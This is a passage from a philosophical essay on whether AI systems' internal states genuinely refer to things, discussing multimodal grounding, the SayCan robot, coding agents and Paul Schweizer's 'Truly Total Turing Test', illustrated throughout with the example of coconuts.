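If a model is trained on images as well as text, it could have a state that responds both to the word "coconut" and to photographs of coconuts. Such a state would covary with something beyond patterns in text. If researchers could edit it and change the model's answers about both the word and the photographs, it would be hard to argue that the state was only about the word. A sceptic could still say that it was only about how coconuts look in photographs, but this doubt is narrower than the one about the octopus, which had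 no access to how anything looked. The judge's messages contain no pictures, but that doesn't matter if the model connected the word to the images earlier, just as a person taking a Turing test in a windowless room can still mean coconuts by "coconut".

Acting on the world, unlike seeing pictures, gives a system tasks whose success depends on real objects. Williams describes SayCan, a 2022 system in which a language model controls a robot. If someone says they have spilled a drink, it breaks the job into steps, finds a sponge and wipes up the mess. Its success depends on whether the robot picks up a sponge, not on whether "sponge" was a likely word. A robot sent to fetch a coconut would fail if it came back with a melon, and if it learned from the failure, coconuts would have helped to shape its states.

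Most of today's agents act through software rather than physically. For the coding programs that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, success depends on whether the code runs, not on what people tend to write or what a rater prefers. So the case that a coding agent's states are about its files and programs is stronger than the case that a text-trained model's states are about coconuts.

This suggests that grounding may vary from one subject to another within a single machine. An agent that searches the web for coconut recipes only receives more text. But if it orders coconuts for a shop and has to deal with complaints when mangoes arrive, its success depends partly on the fruit itself. For things it never acts on, the agent would still have to rely on other speakers to fix what its words are about, as people do when they talk about Newton.

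### Machines that make their own language

Paul Schweizer, who argued that computation needs no content, asks for a much harder test. In *The Externalist Foundations of a Truly Total Turing Test* (2012), he sets aside his doubts about content and assumes that a mind needs meaning. He agrees with Harnad that words alone are not enough. He says that a machine with no eyes, hands or mouth isn't talking about hamburgers when it types the word. The same would apply to coconuts.

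But Schweizer thinks a robot could pass Harnad's test and still mean nothing by its words. A robot might leave the factory with English already installed. On its first day, it could describe a coconut and pick one out from a pile of fruit, but it would never have had anything to do with coconuts or with the people who talk about them. Schweizer accepts that after years of living among English speakers, the robot might become a member of their community and use the word as they do.

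Even then, it would rely on a language that people made. To pass Schweizer's "Truly Total Turing Test", a whole community of such machines would therefore have to create a comparable language and culture, starting from the kind of surroundings our ancestors faced before they could speak. Human beings have already passed, and so would any Martians who had developed a language. If a type of machine couldn't do it, Schweizer says, the mental states we ascribe to machines of that type would be "inescapably derivative". He compares such machines to a chess program that beats the people who invented chess but could never have invented a game.

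Schweizer uses "derivative" to mean that the machine depends on a language created by another kind of thinker. This differs from "derived" meaning, which states have only because someone interprets them. He accepts that a robot that had settled into an English-speaking community could use "coconut" meaningfully even if its type could not have invented the word. His test therefore sets a standard for being our intellectual equals, and failing it wouldn't refute the ownership claim.

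It would also be odd to make the content of one speaker's thoughts depend on what others of the same type could have achieved. No individual person invented English, and someone who could learn a language but could never have helped to create one could still think about coconuts. For machines, it is also unclear what the type is. The same transformer design can learn Othello, proteins or English, and language models that already know English can't start without a language, as our ancestors did.

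A smaller version of the test would bear more directly on whether a system's content is its own. Suppose two coconut-sorting robots began using a new word for a kind of blemish that no person had noticed, and used it to decide which coconuts to throw away. Most of their words would still come from people, but they could not have borrowed the new word's reference from human speakers, because none had ever referred to the blemish.
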